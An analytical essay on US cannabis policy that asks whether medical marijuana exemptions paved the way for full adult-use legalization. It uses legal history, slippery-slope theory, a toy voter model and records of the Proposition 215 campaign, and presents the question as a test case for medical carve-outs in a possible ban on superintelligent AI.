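# Medical cannabis exemptions and the road to full legalization: a test case for medical exemptions in an AI ban

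## Cannabis prohibition, medical exemptions and the claim to be tested

Cannabis, which American statutes call marijuana, has been under an outright federal ban since 1970 and under state bans for much longer. In 1996 California voters exempted medical users from their state's ban. Most other states followed, and since 2012 nearly half of all states have gone on to lift the ban for all adults. A medical exemption here means a rule that lets people use or supply a banned thing for medical purposes while the ban stays in force for everyone else. The wedge claim is that such an exemption helped cause the later repeal of the ban.

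### How a state can lift a ban that the federal government keeps

California was one of the first states to prohibit the sale and possession of cannabis, in 1913. Congress did little about the drug until the Marihuana Tax Act of 1937, and even that act did not outlaw it, as the Supreme Court recounted in *Gonzales v. Raich* (2005). The act required everyone who imported, produced, sold or dealt in cannabis to register, file reports, and pay an annual tax plus a tax on each transfer. Doctors could still prescribe it if they completed burdensome paperwork. But dealers who complied often exposed themselves to prosecution under state law, and that risk, together with the taxes, nearly ended the trade.

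Congress replaced the tax with a prohibition in the Controlled Substances Act of 1970. The act sorts drugs into five schedules by their accepted medical uses, potential for abuse and effects on the body. Schedule I, the strictest, is for drugs with a high potential for abuse, no accepted medical use and no accepted safety under medical supervision. Congress put cannabis in Schedule I partly on the advice of a health official who wanted it kept there at least until studies then under way had finished. Making, selling or possessing cannabis became a federal crime, except for approved research. The ban rested partly on a finding that cannabis was not a medicine, so a state that exempted patients was disputing that finding as well as softening a penalty. In 2018 Congress removed hemp, which is cannabis with very little of the intoxicating compound, from the ban, and certain other cannabis products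 came under separate rules. The rest stayed in Schedule I until April 2026, when the Justice Department moved state-licensed medical cannabis to Schedule III, which is for drugs that doctors may prescribe under controls; recreational use remains a federal offense, according to the Congressional Research Service's *State Marijuana Laws and the Dormant Commerce Clause* (2026).

A state may repeal its own penalties for cannabis at any time. The legal scholar Mason Marks explains why in *Disentangling Drug Rescheduling, Decriminalization, and Legalization* (2026). In *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), a sports betting case, the Supreme Court held that Congress may not give orders to state legislatures, whether to pass a prohibition or to keep one. But a state cannot repeal the federal prohibition, and federal agents may still enforce it.

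In 2002 federal agents destroyed six cannabis plants belonging to Diane Monson, a Californian with severe back pain, even though county officials had concluded that state law allowed the plants. In *Raich*, the Supreme Court upheld the federal power to do so, because Congress could reasonably fear that homegrown medical cannabis would end up in the illegal market and that exempting it would leave "a gaping hole" in the federal act.

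But federal agents seldom use this power. The Congressional Research Service's *Rescheduling Medical Marijuana* (2026) reports that federal courts sentenced 383 people for cannabis trafficking in fiscal year 2025, down from 3,381 in 2016, and that they sentence relatively few people for possession. Every year since fiscal 2015, Congress has also forbidden the Justice Department to spend money on stopping states from carrying out their medical cannabis laws. Federal courts have interpreted this as barring some prosecutions of people who obey those laws. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Status of Marijuana and the Policy Gap with States* (2026), the bar does not cover adult use. For most users, then, the state ban is the one that matters, and repealing it largely ends prohibition in that state, even if cannabis is still illegal under federal law.

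Federal law is less likely to override a state law that removes state penalties than one that licenses a trade federal law forbids. Marks cites *Emerald Steel*, in which Oregon's highest court held that federal law overrode a clause authorizing patients to use cannabis, but left in place the part of the same act that exempted them from state criminal penalties.

### Decriminalization, medical exemption and adult-use legalization

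States have loosened their bans in three ways, and the wedge claim concerns only two of them.

Decriminalization removes or lowers the criminal penalties for possessing a small amount of cannabis for personal use. Cannabis usually remains unlawful, a user may still get a fine, and selling it is still a crime. Oregon was the first state to decriminalize, replacing criminal punishment for possession with a fine in 1973, and Marks counts five other states with similar reforms in that early wave. *Marijuana legalization and historical trends in marijuana use among US residents* counts 11 states because it includes every state that reduced its possession penalties at the time.

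A medical exemption covers only people with a medical reason to use cannabis, which a doctor normally has to confirm. California's Proposition 215, passed in 1996, protected patients and their caregivers who grew or possessed cannabis with a physician's recommendation or approval. It worked as an affirmative defense, meaning that a patient could defeat a charge by showing that the use was medical. It did not set up licensed shops. Some states have passed much narrower exemptions that allow only cannabis oils and similar products with little THC, the intoxicating compound. Official counts generally list these states separately.

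Adult-use (or recreational) legalization removes the ban for all adults, in practice those aged 21 and over. It usually comes with licensed production and sale, but Virginia, for example, legalized possession and home growing years before it settled on a date for shops to open.

Writers on drug law use these terms differently. Marks classes Proposition 215 as decriminalization because it licensed nobody, while the legal scholar Robert Mikos, whom Marks discusses, would call any full removal of penalties "legalization". The sociologist Lane Kenworthy, in *Marijuana legalization* (2023), divides legalization into two kinds, depending on whether it stops at small quantities. The useful distinction for the wedge claim is who escapes the ban. Decriminalization relaxes the ban for every small-scale user, while a medical exemption separates users seen as deserving from the rest. The wedge claim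 is that this separation between medical and other users did not last.

### From 1996 to 2026

Colorado voters added a medical exemption to their state constitution in 2000, four years after California adopted one. In 2012 Colorado and Washington became the first states to legalize adult use. Both did so by ballot initiative, in which citizens propose a law by petition and voters decide whether to pass it. Beau Kilmer, a drug policy researcher at the RAND Corporation, said in MPR News' *Looking ahead to U.S. marijuana legalization* (2012) that no modern jurisdiction had previously lifted its ban on the commercial production and distribution of cannabis for non-medical use. By 2016 eight states had legalized adult use, including California.

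Counts of the current laws differ slightly depending on the date and on what counts as a real medical program. The table compares figures from the Congressional Research Service with those in *Medical Marijuana State-by-State Overview* (2026), from the Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the boards that license doctors, and *Key Marijuana Policy Reform* (2026), from the Marijuana Policy Project, which campaigns for legalization.

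| States with | Congressional Research Service, March 2026 | Federation of State Medical Boards, May 2026 | Marijuana Policy Project, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult-use legalization | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| A full medical exemption | 40 | 39 | 41 |
| Low-THC products only | 8 | 8 | not given |
| Neither kind of medical law | 2 | 3 | not given |

The count rose from 40 to 41 because Georgia upgraded its low-THC program to a full one in 2026. The adult-use states are also among the medical states, so the rows overlap. The District of Columbia and several territories also have medical and adult-use laws.

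The Marijuana Policy Project counts 31 states that have either decriminalized or legalized possession, and 19 that can still jail people for it. Since 41 states have medical exemptions, at least ten must exempt patients while keeping jail as a possible penalty for everyone else. A state can evidently exempt patients without being lenient toward other users. All 24 states that have legalized adult use had a medical exemption first, and the other 17 states with an exemption have not legalized adult use.

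As of March 2026, no state had reversed its legalization of either medical or adult use, according to the Congressional Research Service. In November 2026, Massachusetts voters rejected a measure that would have ended non-medical sales and home growing but kept the medical market, as reported in Law360's *Mass., Idaho Voters Defeat Anti-Cannabis Ballot Measures*.

### What the wedge claim asserts

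People who cite cannabis as a warning about medical exemptions tend to combine several claims. These are better assessed separately, because the evidence for each is different and some may be true even if others are false.

1. Did the exemptions widen? Widening is growth of an exemption, in law or in practice, while the ban itself remains: more illnesses on the list, easier access to a willing doctor, more patients, more shops.
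2. Did the exemptions help cause repeal? This is the wedge claim proper.
3. Would the same thing happen under a different ban?

Evidence that medical exemptions widen would not establish that they lead to repeal. An exemption could grow until anyone with back pain qualified, and the ban could still stand for decades if voters were content to keep up the fiction that the use was medical. A state could also repeal its ban while its exemption was still small. Even proof that exemptions brought down cannabis bans would not establish that they bring down bans in general.

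The question about repeal is the hard one, and the order of events cannot answer it. Every adult-use state had an exemption first, but this is much weaker evidence for the wedge claim than it looks. A common cause of both the exemption and the later repeal would also explain that order. The obvious candidate is public opinion. If people were growing more tolerant of cannabis anyway, they would have voted for the milder reform first and the stronger one later.

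Suppose that a law passes once half of a state's voters favor it, that support for medical use is always 20 points higher than support for adult use, and that both rise by one point a year. Every state will then exempt medical use 20 years before it legalizes adult use, but the exemption will have played no part in legalization, which would have arrived on the same date without it. California's actual interval, from 1996 to 2016, was also 20 years, and we can't tell from those two dates alone whether its exemption contributed substantially to legalization or had no effect, as in the hypothetical. The assumption that medical use is more popular is realistic. The Marijuana Policy Project puts national support for it at nearly 90%, compared with what it calls "a solid majority" for adult use.

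The 17 states that have a medical exemption but have not fully legalized cannabis do not settle the matter either. A defender of the wedge claim can reply that these states have not had enough time, and a defender of the common-cause explanation can reply that voters there have not yet moved far enough toward legalization.

There is some reason to suspect that a common cause lies behind both medical exemptions and full legalization. Oregon eased its penalties in 1973, more than twenty years before any state had a medical exemption like California's, and was later among the first eight states to legalize adult use. A medical exemption therefore can't be what first made Oregonians lenient toward cannabis users. Other lasting differences between states may matter too. In *Influence of Socio-Ecological and Economic Correlates on Marijuana Legalization Policy* (2025), Mashooq Salehin and Vijayan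 Pillai gave each state a score of 1 if it had legalized neither medical nor adult use by 2018, 2 for medical use only and 3 for both. They found that the score was associated with six characteristics taken together: household income, high school completion, two measures of teenage cannabis use, and teenagers' participation in religious and in other organized activities. If the same traits go with both reforms, they could have led a state to pass first one law and then the other. But the study measured the traits in the late 2010s, long after many of the laws had passed, and teenage cannabis use could be a result of a lenient law as easily as a cause of one. The study therefore identifies possible common causes but cannot show that any of them led to the laws.

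Public opinion is especially hard to account for, because it may have led to both the exemption and repeal, and it may also be how the exemption led to repeal. If seeing cancer patients use cannabis legally made voters more relaxed about the drug, and those voters then legalized it, an analyst who controlled for opinion would remove the effect they were trying to measure. Both explanations can be partly right. Support for legalization may have been rising anyway and the exemption may have sped it up, so the question would be how many years sooner repeal came as a result. The exemption could also have delayed repeal, if exempting the most sympathetic users made wider reform less urgent.

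Distinguishing these possibilities requires evidence beyond the order of events. If exemptions led to legalization, states that adopted them should have legalized sooner than similar states that did not, and attitudes should have shifted faster after an exemption than before it. If a common cause produced both, the date of a state's exemption should not help predict legalization or attitudes after accounting for what else was happening in the state.

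The question about other bans matters in practice because of artificial intelligence. Proposals to ban superintelligence, which roughly means AI that exceeds human ability across nearly all cognitive tasks, often promise to keep medical AI, since few voters want to give up a possible cure for cancer. Cannabis is probably the best documented recent case of a ban that fell after a sympathetic medical exemption, with three decades of evidence from fifty states that could each choose their own law. But it is only one case, and it attracts attention partly because the ban fell. Even a firm finding that the exemptions caused repeal would apply to AI only if the same mechanism operated there. Patients and recreational users wanted the same plant, whereas a ban on superintelligence might exempt only narrow AI, which is built for a single kind of task, such as predicting the structure of proteins,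 and differs from what the ban would prohibit.

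## Theory: how an exemption could weaken a ban, or protect it

People who make a slippery slope argument against a medical exemption believe that it may do no harm in itself but will help others get something worse. In *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (2003), the legal scholar Eugene Volokh set out to replace the metaphor with the actual ways one law can make another more likely. He counts as a slippery slope any case in which a decision that someone might favor materially raises the chance that others will later make a decision that person opposes. Under this definition, the risk depends much more on whether later voters and legislators will stop at the line between medical and recreational use than on how clear that line is on paper.

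Under some conditions, a medical exemption will not lead to full legalization. Suppose that 30% of voters want a full ban, 40% want only a medical exemption, and 30% want adult-use legalization, and that people at either extreme would rather have the exemption than the opposite extreme. (The percentages come from Volokh's example about street cameras.) The medical-only voters can join the legalizers to pass the exemption, then join the prohibitionists to block anything further. The law stays there as long as nobody's preferences change, so anyone who claims that an exemption leads to full legalization has to explain what the exemption changes. Volokh suggests several possibilities, mostly as hypotheticals, because he thinks it is generally very hard to tell whether an earlier law caused a later one or the later one would have passed anyway.

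### What could change once an exemption is law

An exemption could make the next step cheaper. Suppose 60% of voters would like police cameras with face recognition, another 20% would like cameras without it, and 20% want no cameras. Suppose also that 30% of each group of camera supporters think cameras cost too much. A proposal for cameras with face recognition then gets 42% of the vote and fails, while plain cameras get 56% and pass, because both groups of supporters vote for them. Once the city has bought the cameras, the cost objection disappears and face recognition passes with 60%, even though nobody has changed their opinion of surveillance.

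A state that licenses medical growers and shops has already paid for inspectors and testing rules that an adult-use market could share. It has also learned how to run such a market, which may win over voters whose only worry was that the government would run it badly. If the medical program goes badly, though, those voters will become more skeptical. This mechanism requires a licensed program, which California's 1996 exemption did not create.

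Some voters may also dislike a halfway law more than either alternative. Volokh illustrates this with school vouchers, assuming that any change in the law needs 55% of the vote. Vouchers for all private schools would get only 50% if proposed at the outset, but vouchers for secular schools alone get 60% and pass. Then 20% of voters, who would have preferred no vouchers, object that it is unfair to fund secular schools and leave out religious ones, and with their help the full program passes with 60%. Similarly, a voter who would have kept cannabis banned for everyone may find it unfair or dishonest that a person with a cooperative doctor can buy what a neighbor can go to jail for. Volokh uses the same arithmetic to show how a laxly enforced cannabis ban could lead to a harsh one, since people who would have left the drug legal may still hate to see a law flouted. Voters annoyed by a loosely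 enforced exemption could therefore support a crackdown as easily as repeal of the ban.

Volokh's attitude-altering slope, unlike these two mechanisms, requires people to think better of cannabis. Most people have no settled view on most laws, and he thinks they often reasonably treat the law itself as evidence. Someone who knows nothing about peyote may infer from Congress's ban that it is dangerous. In a survey Volokh cites, support for racial preferences in federal contracting rose from 43% to 57% when interviewers told people that Congress had enacted them. Voters who reason this way will take a medical cannabis law as a sign that cannabis is fairly safe. Volokh expects the effect to be larger when swing voters don't feel strongly, when they trust the institution that made the law, and when the subject looks technical. Medicine does look technical, but the first exemptions came from ballot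 initiatives, and voters have less reason to defer to other voters than to a health agency.

An exemption's effect on a ban depends largely on the reason people come to associate with the exemption. Because actions in law and policy usually need a justification, Rizzo and Whitman's *The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent* explains slippery slopes through the arguments people give for each step. An exemption remembered as a mercy to the dying gives voters no reason to go further, but it supports repeal if they remember it as an admission that cannabis is not dangerous enough to ban. Volokh warns that, as the original debate fades, advocates can attach a broader reason to a law than its supporters had in mind. An accumulation of exceptions may have a similar effect. People can accept one exception and still believe in the rule, but after enough of them some will conclude that the exceptions have become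 the rule. Widening the exemption could therefore lead toward repeal, because each illness that legislators add to the list of qualifying conditions would make the ban look a little less like a principle.

The next step can also look smaller from the new position. In one experiment, half the subjects preferred a mid-priced camera to a cheap one. When the experimenters added an expensive model, subjects preferred the mid-priced camera to the cheap one by more than two and a half to one. Volokh suggests that laws work similarly. While cannabis is illegal for everyone, adult-use legalization is the most extreme option under debate. Once patients have access, it may become the middle option, between the medical program and something bolder, such as legalizing other drugs. He also describes a simpler process, in which people ignore each small change in a series and so fail to notice the large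 one they add up to. That seems a good account of how an exemption might widen one medical condition at a time, but a poor account of repeal, because voters are likely to notice a ballot measure to legalize cannabis.

Finally, a law can alter who has political power. Volokh gives the example of gun registration. If registration is enough of a nuisance, fewer people will buy guns, and fewer voters will resist confiscation. A medical exemption would have the opposite effect, giving more people, such as patients, growers and shop owners, a stake in legal cannabis. A victory may also strengthen the winning side, since legislators and donors like to back a side with momentum.

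### Five channels from medical cannabis to legalization

RAND researcher Beau Kilmer and psychologist Robert MacCoun applied this kind of reasoning to cannabis in *How Medical Marijuana Smoothed the Transition to Marijuana Legalization in the United States* (2017). They proposed five channels, each of which implies something an observer could look for.

The medical campaigns, they argued, proved that reformers could use ballot initiatives to change the law on the supply of cannabis. The lesson could also reach states that have no initiatives. *Selling Cannabis Regulation* points out that a successful initiative in one state may influence the legislature in another, and that even a losing one can show legislators what voters want. If medical initiatives did help bring about full legalization in this way, the people who ran and paid for them should have gone on to run adult-use initiatives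 by similar methods, and the first states to legalize should have been ones that allowed initiatives. Colorado and Washington, the first two, fit this prediction. However, states where voters could bypass a reluctant legislature would also have gone first if rising public support everywhere had driven both medical and adult-use legalization.

Another channel was a change in public attitudes that made the existing drug policy less secure. This is close to Volokh's attitude-altering slope, which works on people who use the law to fill a gap in their knowledge. It could have affected many people, since more than a fifth of Americans lived in states with a medical exemption by the early 2000s, according to *From Killer Weed to Popular Medicine*. If this channel was real, opinion in those states should have shifted faster after the exemption, especially among people without a firm view.

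Kilmer and MacCoun also thought that the medical years produced evidence reformers could use to calm fears about legalization. Researchers could measure outcomes such as teenage use or traffic deaths where sales were legal, as in California or Colorado, and campaigners could point to the results if the feared harms did not appear. If Kilmer and MacCoun were right, campaigns should have cited the record of the medical states, and support for legalization should have risen after good news and fallen after bad. The evidence could have swayed voters even if it was unsound, because, as Volokh points out, people tend to credit a law with whatever improvement follows it, even if something else caused it. They are also more likely to do so when the benefits go to identifiable people, as relief from pain does, while the harms are spread thinly.

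The medical exemptions also created a visible cannabis industry. This fits the shift in political power that Volokh describes, though the shops might also have made the trade look ordinary to people who never went in. If the industry mattered, states with many medical shops should have legalized sooner than states whose exemptions only protected patients from prosecution, and medical businesses should have donated to adult-use campaigns. Donation records can settle the second point fairly directly. The first is harder to test, because a state that is more tolerant of cannabis is likely both to allow more shops and to legalize sooner.

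The last channel is federal tolerance. By leaving medical markets mostly alone, the federal government showed that it would accept state cannabis sales and the tax revenue they bring. Such revenue can matter a good deal to whether a ban survives. Wallach and Rauch (2016), in *Bootleggers, Baptists, bureaucrats, and bongs*, note that alcohol taxes supplied more than 30% of federal revenue as late as 1910, and they argue that national Prohibition was impossible until an income tax could replace the money. If federal tolerance encouraged states, reform should have sped up after lenient federal signals and slowed down after threats. But the signals were mixed. In 2010, when California was considering legalization, Attorney General Eric Holder threatened to block it, even though the state had had a medical exemption for 14 years. Congress did not begin to shield state medical programs until fiscal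 2015. Voters in Colorado and Washington therefore had some reason to hope for tolerance in 2012 but no assurance of it.

Some of these effects would spread across state borders. A campaigner in Ohio could learn from a Californian initiative, and voters anywhere could read that the federal government had let medical shops stay open. Knowing patients, or being familiar with a local industry, would mostly affect people in the same state. Comparing states with and without exemptions can therefore detect the local effects but will miss much of the national ones. Finding no difference would be evidence against the wedge claim but would not refute it.

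### How an exemption could protect the ban

The opposing theory is that an exemption protects a ban by sparing the people whose arrests are hardest to defend. Arresting a cancer patient is harder to defend than arresting a dealer, so patients give reformers their best case against the law. Once the state exempts patients, recreational users and sellers still face arrest, but most voters care less about them. Volokh describes a similar effect when a state first bans cannabis. The most law-abiding dealers leave the trade and some users quit, so the typical offender becomes less sympathetic and more voters support harsh treatment of those who remain. A medical exemption would also make the typical offender less sympathetic, by making patients' use legal.

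An exemption would also divide the reformers. Patients and their families may stop campaigning once they have what they need, and voters who wanted to help them can feel that the problem has been dealt with. In the 30%, 40% and 30% example, these people are the middle group, and the legalizers cannot win without them. Opponents of legalization may also grow more active. Volokh allows that gun registration might energize gun-rights groups and make further controls less likely. An exemption that people openly abused might likewise energize prohibitionists and make full legalization less likely.

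A ban may not last even if the state refuses to exempt anyone. Volokh acknowledges that refusing a modest reform can bring on the larger one if voters come to see the modest reform's opponents as obstinate. If the only choices are to punish patients or legalize cannabis for everyone, some people who disapprove of the drug will choose to legalize it. This seems to me the most serious problem for the wedge claim, because a full ban may be less stable than a ban with an exemption.

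The exempted suppliers may come to support the ban too. Wallach and Rauch use the phrase "bootleggers and Baptists", which the economist Bruce Yandle coined for the supporters of laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists back such laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers back them quietly because they sell more when the legal outlets shut. Wallach and Rauch count businesses with a stake in medical cannabis among the interests that long resisted cannabis legalization. A licensed medical seller has a protected market, and repeal would let in competitors. The industry can also hurt legalization by supporting it. In 2015 Ohio voters rejected an initiative that would have confined cannabis production to ten sites, all controlled by the backers who had put more than $20 million into the campaign. The visible industry in Kilmer and MacCoun's account could thus help or hurt legalization,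 depending on what its owners expect to gain and how voters react to them.

If the opposing theory is right and exemptions protect bans, support for full legalization should stall or dip after an exemption passes, patients' groups should stop campaigning, and medical sellers should spend money to oppose repeal of the ban. Some states that refused an exemption should also have gone straight to adult-use legalization. None has, though the states that held out longest may be the ones least tolerant of cannabis. Wallach and Rauch's account of how legalization succeeded poses another problem for the theory. They credit reformers with shifting attention, in the late 2000s, from the harms of using cannabis to the harms of criminalizing it. An exemption should weaken that argument by removing its most sympathetic examples, yet legalization won in Colorado and Washington, which already exempted patients.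 Enough voters there evidently objected to punishing other users as well.

The design of the exemption may decide which theory applies. *Options and Issues Regarding Marijuana Legalization* (Caulkins, Kilmer and colleagues, 2015) describes some state medical systems as an adjunct to health care and others as a loophole for recreational users. An adjunct to health care removes patients' needs as an argument for full legalization and gives other people little contact with legal cannabis. A loophole makes the trade familiar and the ban look ineffective, but it also gives recreational users less reason to campaign for legalization, since they can already buy what they want.

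### An invented example with 100 voters

Both theories can be true of the same state at different times. In an invented example, 100 voters must choose between keeping a cannabis ban and repealing it for all adults.

- 60 voters support the ban whether or not it exempts patients.
- 25 voters support repeal in either case.
- 15 voters disapprove of recreational use but refuse to support a ban that punishes patients. They vote for repeal if there is no exemption and for the ban if there is one.

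The ban has 60 votes without an exemption and 75 with one. The exemption therefore makes the ban more popular on the day it passes, as the opposing theory predicts.

Suppose that each year one of the 60 firm supporters comes to accept adult use for reasons unrelated to the exemption. In a state with an exemption, seeing patients use cannabis legally changes the minds of either one or two more supporters a year.

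| Years later | Votes for the ban, no exemption | Exemption changes one extra mind a year | Exemption changes two extra minds a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 75 | 75 |
| 5 | 55 | 65 | 60 |
| 9 | 51 | 57 | 48 |
| 11 | 49 | 53 | 42 |
| 13 | 47 | 49 | 36 |
| 15 | 45 | 45 | 30 |
| 20 | 40 | 35 | 15 |

Without an exemption, the ban loses its majority in year 11. If the exemption turns one extra voter a year against the ban, the majority lasts until year 13. People then come to accept cannabis twice as fast, but repeal still comes two years later because the exemption added 15 votes for the ban at the start. If the exemption turns two extra voters a year, repeal comes in year 9, two years earlier than without it. The break-even rate is 1.5 extra voters a year, because support without an exemption falls to 50 after ten years, and at that rate the ban loses the 15 added votes over the same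 ten years.

So an exemption weakens a ban only if it changes enough minds, for long enough, to outweigh the loss of voters who would have backed repeal only to protect patients. The size of that group matters as much as the rate of persuasion. If it contained only five voters, changing even one extra mind a year would bring repeal forward.

The timing and wording of a poll also matter. If the exemption changes one extra mind a year, then in year 5, 35 voters accept adult use in the state with the exemption, compared with 30 in the state without it. But 65 voters in the first state would vote to keep the ban, compared with 55 in the second. A pollster who asked whether adult use was acceptable would conclude that the exemption had weakened the ban, while one who asked how people would vote on repeal would conclude that it had strengthened the ban. By year 20, both would conclude that the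 exemption had weakened it.

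## Campaign records: what advocates and opponents intended

Many of the people who campaigned for medical cannabis also wanted to legalize it for all adults, and some hoped medical legalization would help bring that about. Others only wanted to keep sick people out of jail, and a few later fought adult-use legalization. Opponents have long quoted the campaigners who wanted full legalization as proof that the medical exemption was a trick.

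### Robert Randall and the federal supply program

Legalizers pressed the medical case almost from the start. Keith Stroup, a lawyer, founded the National Organization for the Reform of Marijuana Laws (NORML) in 1970 to work for decriminalization and eventually full legalization. Two years later NORML and two other groups petitioned the federal government to move cannabis out of Schedule I or drop it from the schedules, as the legal historian Lewis Grossman recounts in *Life, Liberty, [and the Pursuit of Happiness]*.

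Robert Randall, the first patient to win an exemption, was not one of them. He was in his twenties and losing his sight to glaucoma. One evening in 1973 he smoked a joint and noticed that the halos he normally saw around streetlights had gone. In 1975 police in Washington, D.C., arrested him for growing cannabis at home. He pleaded necessity, meaning that he had broken the law to prevent a greater harm. Courts almost never accept this defense, but in 1976 a judge acquitted him, finding that his risk of blindness outweighed any harm his cannabis use might do.

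By then federal agencies had also begun to supply him with cannabis from a government farm in Mississippi, under a permit for research on unapproved drugs. When his doctor moved away in 1978 and officials were slow to approve a replacement, Randall sued. The settlement led to a procedure that other patients could use too. About 15 people were in the program by the end of 1990. The next year Randall began sending doctors partly completed forms, AIDS patients flooded the program with requests, and the government announced it would phase the program out. The head of the Public Health Service said the program sent a "bad signal" about drugs. Officials closed it to new patients in 1992 but kept supplying existing ones.

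A federal medical exemption therefore existed for about 16 years without weakening the federal ban, and the government closed it once many people tried to use it. This is only weak evidence against the wedge claim, because hardly any voters could have met one of the patients.

Randall wanted cannabis only for people with serious diseases. NORML had helped pay for his defense, but he came to believe it was exploiting patients to advance legalization. In 1994 he refused to join its National Medical Marijuana Day, partly because he did not want sick people used as props.

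### Stroup's "red herring" remark

People who share Randall's suspicion often quote a 1979 remark by Stroup, which Grossman traces to a February 6 interview in the *Emory Wheel*, Emory University's student newspaper. An opponent of legalization, writing in HuffPost, gives a longer version. In it, Stroup said that NORML was trying to get cannabis reclassified medically, would succeed in doing so for chemotherapy patients in at least 20 states that year, and would be using the issue "as a red herring to give marijuana a good name". A hostile op-ed, the Media Awareness Project's *Souder Battles Fraudulent Marijuana Capitalists*, adds a sentence in which Stroup called this NORML's way of getting at its opponents, who were using drug paraphernalia laws to get at NORML.

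The core of the quotation is probably genuine. Grossman cites the newspaper's date and pages, and calls the remark "ill-phrased" without disputing it. Stroup may have picked the wrong idiom, since a red herring is a distraction and would be an odd way to give something a good name. But even read charitably, he was describing a plan to improve the drug's reputation by associating it with cancer patients.

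Stroup later described NORML's thinking differently in a 2001 letter to Steve Kubby, a Californian medical cannabis campaigner. He recalled a worry that the medical debate would distract from the question NORML cared about most, whether to decriminalize or legalize cannabis for everyone. He had an obvious motive to soften his earlier remark, but the two accounts are compatible, since an organization can fear that an issue will distract the public and also try to benefit from it.

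If NORML had a plan in 1979, it took a generation to succeed, since no state legalized adult use until 33 years after Stroup's interview. About 30 states passed medical cannabis laws between 1978 and 1982, but most of the laws only acknowledged that the drug might have medical value or called for research. Between six and ten states ever gave cannabis to patients. States were repealing the laws or letting them expire before the end of the 1980s. In Congress, Newt Gingrich, later Speaker of the House, sponsored a medical cannabis bill but withdrew his support in 1983. He told Randall that the facts were on his side but "the cultural case is not".

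### Dennis Peron and the AIDS crisis

The AIDS epidemic gave medical cannabis a large and angry constituency. Dennis Peron had sold cannabis in San Francisco since coming home from Vietnam, and had campaigned for legalization through most of the 1970s. According to *Dennis Peron and the Passage of Proposition 215* (2019), a sympathetic account that the journalist Fred Gardner wrote during the 1996 campaign, Peron turned his attention to medical use in 1990, while his partner Jonathan West was dying of AIDS. West smoked cannabis to relieve pain and nausea and restore his appetite. Police raided the couple's home that January and arrested Peron over four ounces of the drug. West, who by then weighed about 90 pounds, testified that it was his, and he died soon afterward.

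In 1991, 80% of San Francisco voters approved Peron's nonbinding measure in favor of medical cannabis. He opened the Cannabis Buyers Club in 1992, according to Gardner, or 1993, according to Grossman. By the summer of 1996 it had almost 10,000 members. Peron estimated that about half of them had AIDS and a tenth had cancer, while others had complaints such as arthritis, insomnia or menstrual cramps. New members needed a doctor's letter confirming a diagnosis, but the doctor did not have to agree that cannabis would help. Peron also sold to anyone over 65, even without a letter.

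Randall's organization refused to endorse the club. Randall thought Peron was using sick people as cover for "a retail pot shop". The evidence suggests Peron's motives were mixed. He had been trying to sell cannabis openly for twenty years, and he had also seen it help West and hundreds of friends with AIDS.

### The Proposition 215 campaign

In 1994 and 1995 the California legislature passed bills that would have exempted patients with AIDS, cancer, multiple sclerosis or glaucoma. According to Gardner, law enforcement had insisted on a closed list of conditions. Governor Pete Wilson vetoed both bills, and Peron's circle decided to pursue a ballot initiative instead.

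Their version was much broader, because it ended with a catch-all clause covering any other illness that cannabis relieves. Tod Mikuriya, a psychiatrist who interviewed the club's members, had proposed the clause after seeing how many different conditions they had. Many activists feared that it would lose votes, but Peron got his way. The episode fits Volokh's warning that refusing a modest reform can bring on a larger one, since California's exemption would have started with four diseases if Wilson had signed either bill.

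The activists at the club voted 39 to 1 to work for the initiative. The dissenter, Jack Herer, objected on principle to seeking anything less than full legalization. Pebbles Trippet, a migraine sufferer with several cannabis arrests, replied that she would not be facing jail if the medical measure won.

The campaign needed about 433,000 valid signatures by late April 1996. By the end of January, Peron's volunteers claimed only 175,000, many of them doubtful. Ethan Nadelmann, who ran a drug policy institute funded by the financier George Soros, rescued the drive with $350,000 from Soros, $300,000 from the insurance executive Peter Lewis, $100,000 from John Sperling, who owned a chain of private colleges, and $50,000 from Laurence Rockefeller. George Zimmer, who ran a menswear chain, lent another $105,000. Nadelmann told Gardner that all these donors considered drug prohibition wasteful and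 costly, so their concern went well beyond patients. According to the Drug Policy Alliance's *Ethan Nadelmann*, he had commissioned polls to find out where the public thought the drug war had gone too far, and medical cannabis ranked first.

In return for the money, Nadelmann wanted a professional in charge, and he chose the political consultant Bill Zimmerman. Zimmerman's television advertisements featured medical professionals and older women, and he kept hippies out of sight. The opponents tried to make the vote about Peron. In August about 100 state agents raided the club, and in October the state had Peron arrested. Support for the measure was 60% in June and slipped over the summer. Gardner reports that the decline stopped on October 1, the day Attorney General Dan Lungren lost his temper at a press conference over a *Doonesbury* comic strip sympathetic to the club.

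The measure passed with 55.6% of the vote, although polls found that fewer than a quarter of Californians wanted to legalize recreational use. If those polls were right, at least 30% of the voters wanted to exempt patients and keep the ban for everyone else, like the middle group in Volokh's example. Both wings of the campaign knew they needed these voters. On election night, Peron begged the crowd at his victory party not to smoke until the polls closed.

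### A goal or a step?

A week before the vote, Kevin Zeese, who led Common Sense for Drug Policy, emailed other reformers to urge restraint if they won. Even if they saw the measure as a step toward full legalization, he wrote, "it is a mistake to say so publicly". His email is better evidence that some advocates hid a further aim from voters than Stroup's remark is, because Zeese wrote it privately and during the campaign.

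Nadelmann was fairly open about his support for legalizing cannabis. In *Mind Alteration*, a 1994 interview that Reason published two years before the vote, he said he had been inclined toward legalizing it. According to a Drug Enforcement Administration email that ProCon has published, the *New York Times* asked him in January 2000 whether medical use would help lead to legalization, and he answered "I hope so". But he did not want to legalize every drug. Even National Families in Action, a group that collects legalizers' statements to discredit them, quotes him as favoring a move toward legal cannabis but not legal heroin.

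Peron's intentions are harder to classify. Soon after the election he told the *New York Times*, "I believe all marijuana use is medical—except for kids," reasoning that relieving stress is a medical purpose. Opponents took this as a confession. Zimmerman complained of "crazies from our own side" who saw the measure as a wedge, and NORML's leaders thought it dishonest to call recreation medicine. But someone who believes all adult use is medical doesn't need a second law, because in his view the exemption already covers every adult. Consistent with that belief, Peron opposed California's adult-use initiatives in 2010 and 2016, though his critics said he was protecting his own cannabis-friendly guesthouse. In effect, he wanted to widen the exemption to cover all adults and saw no point in repealing the ban.

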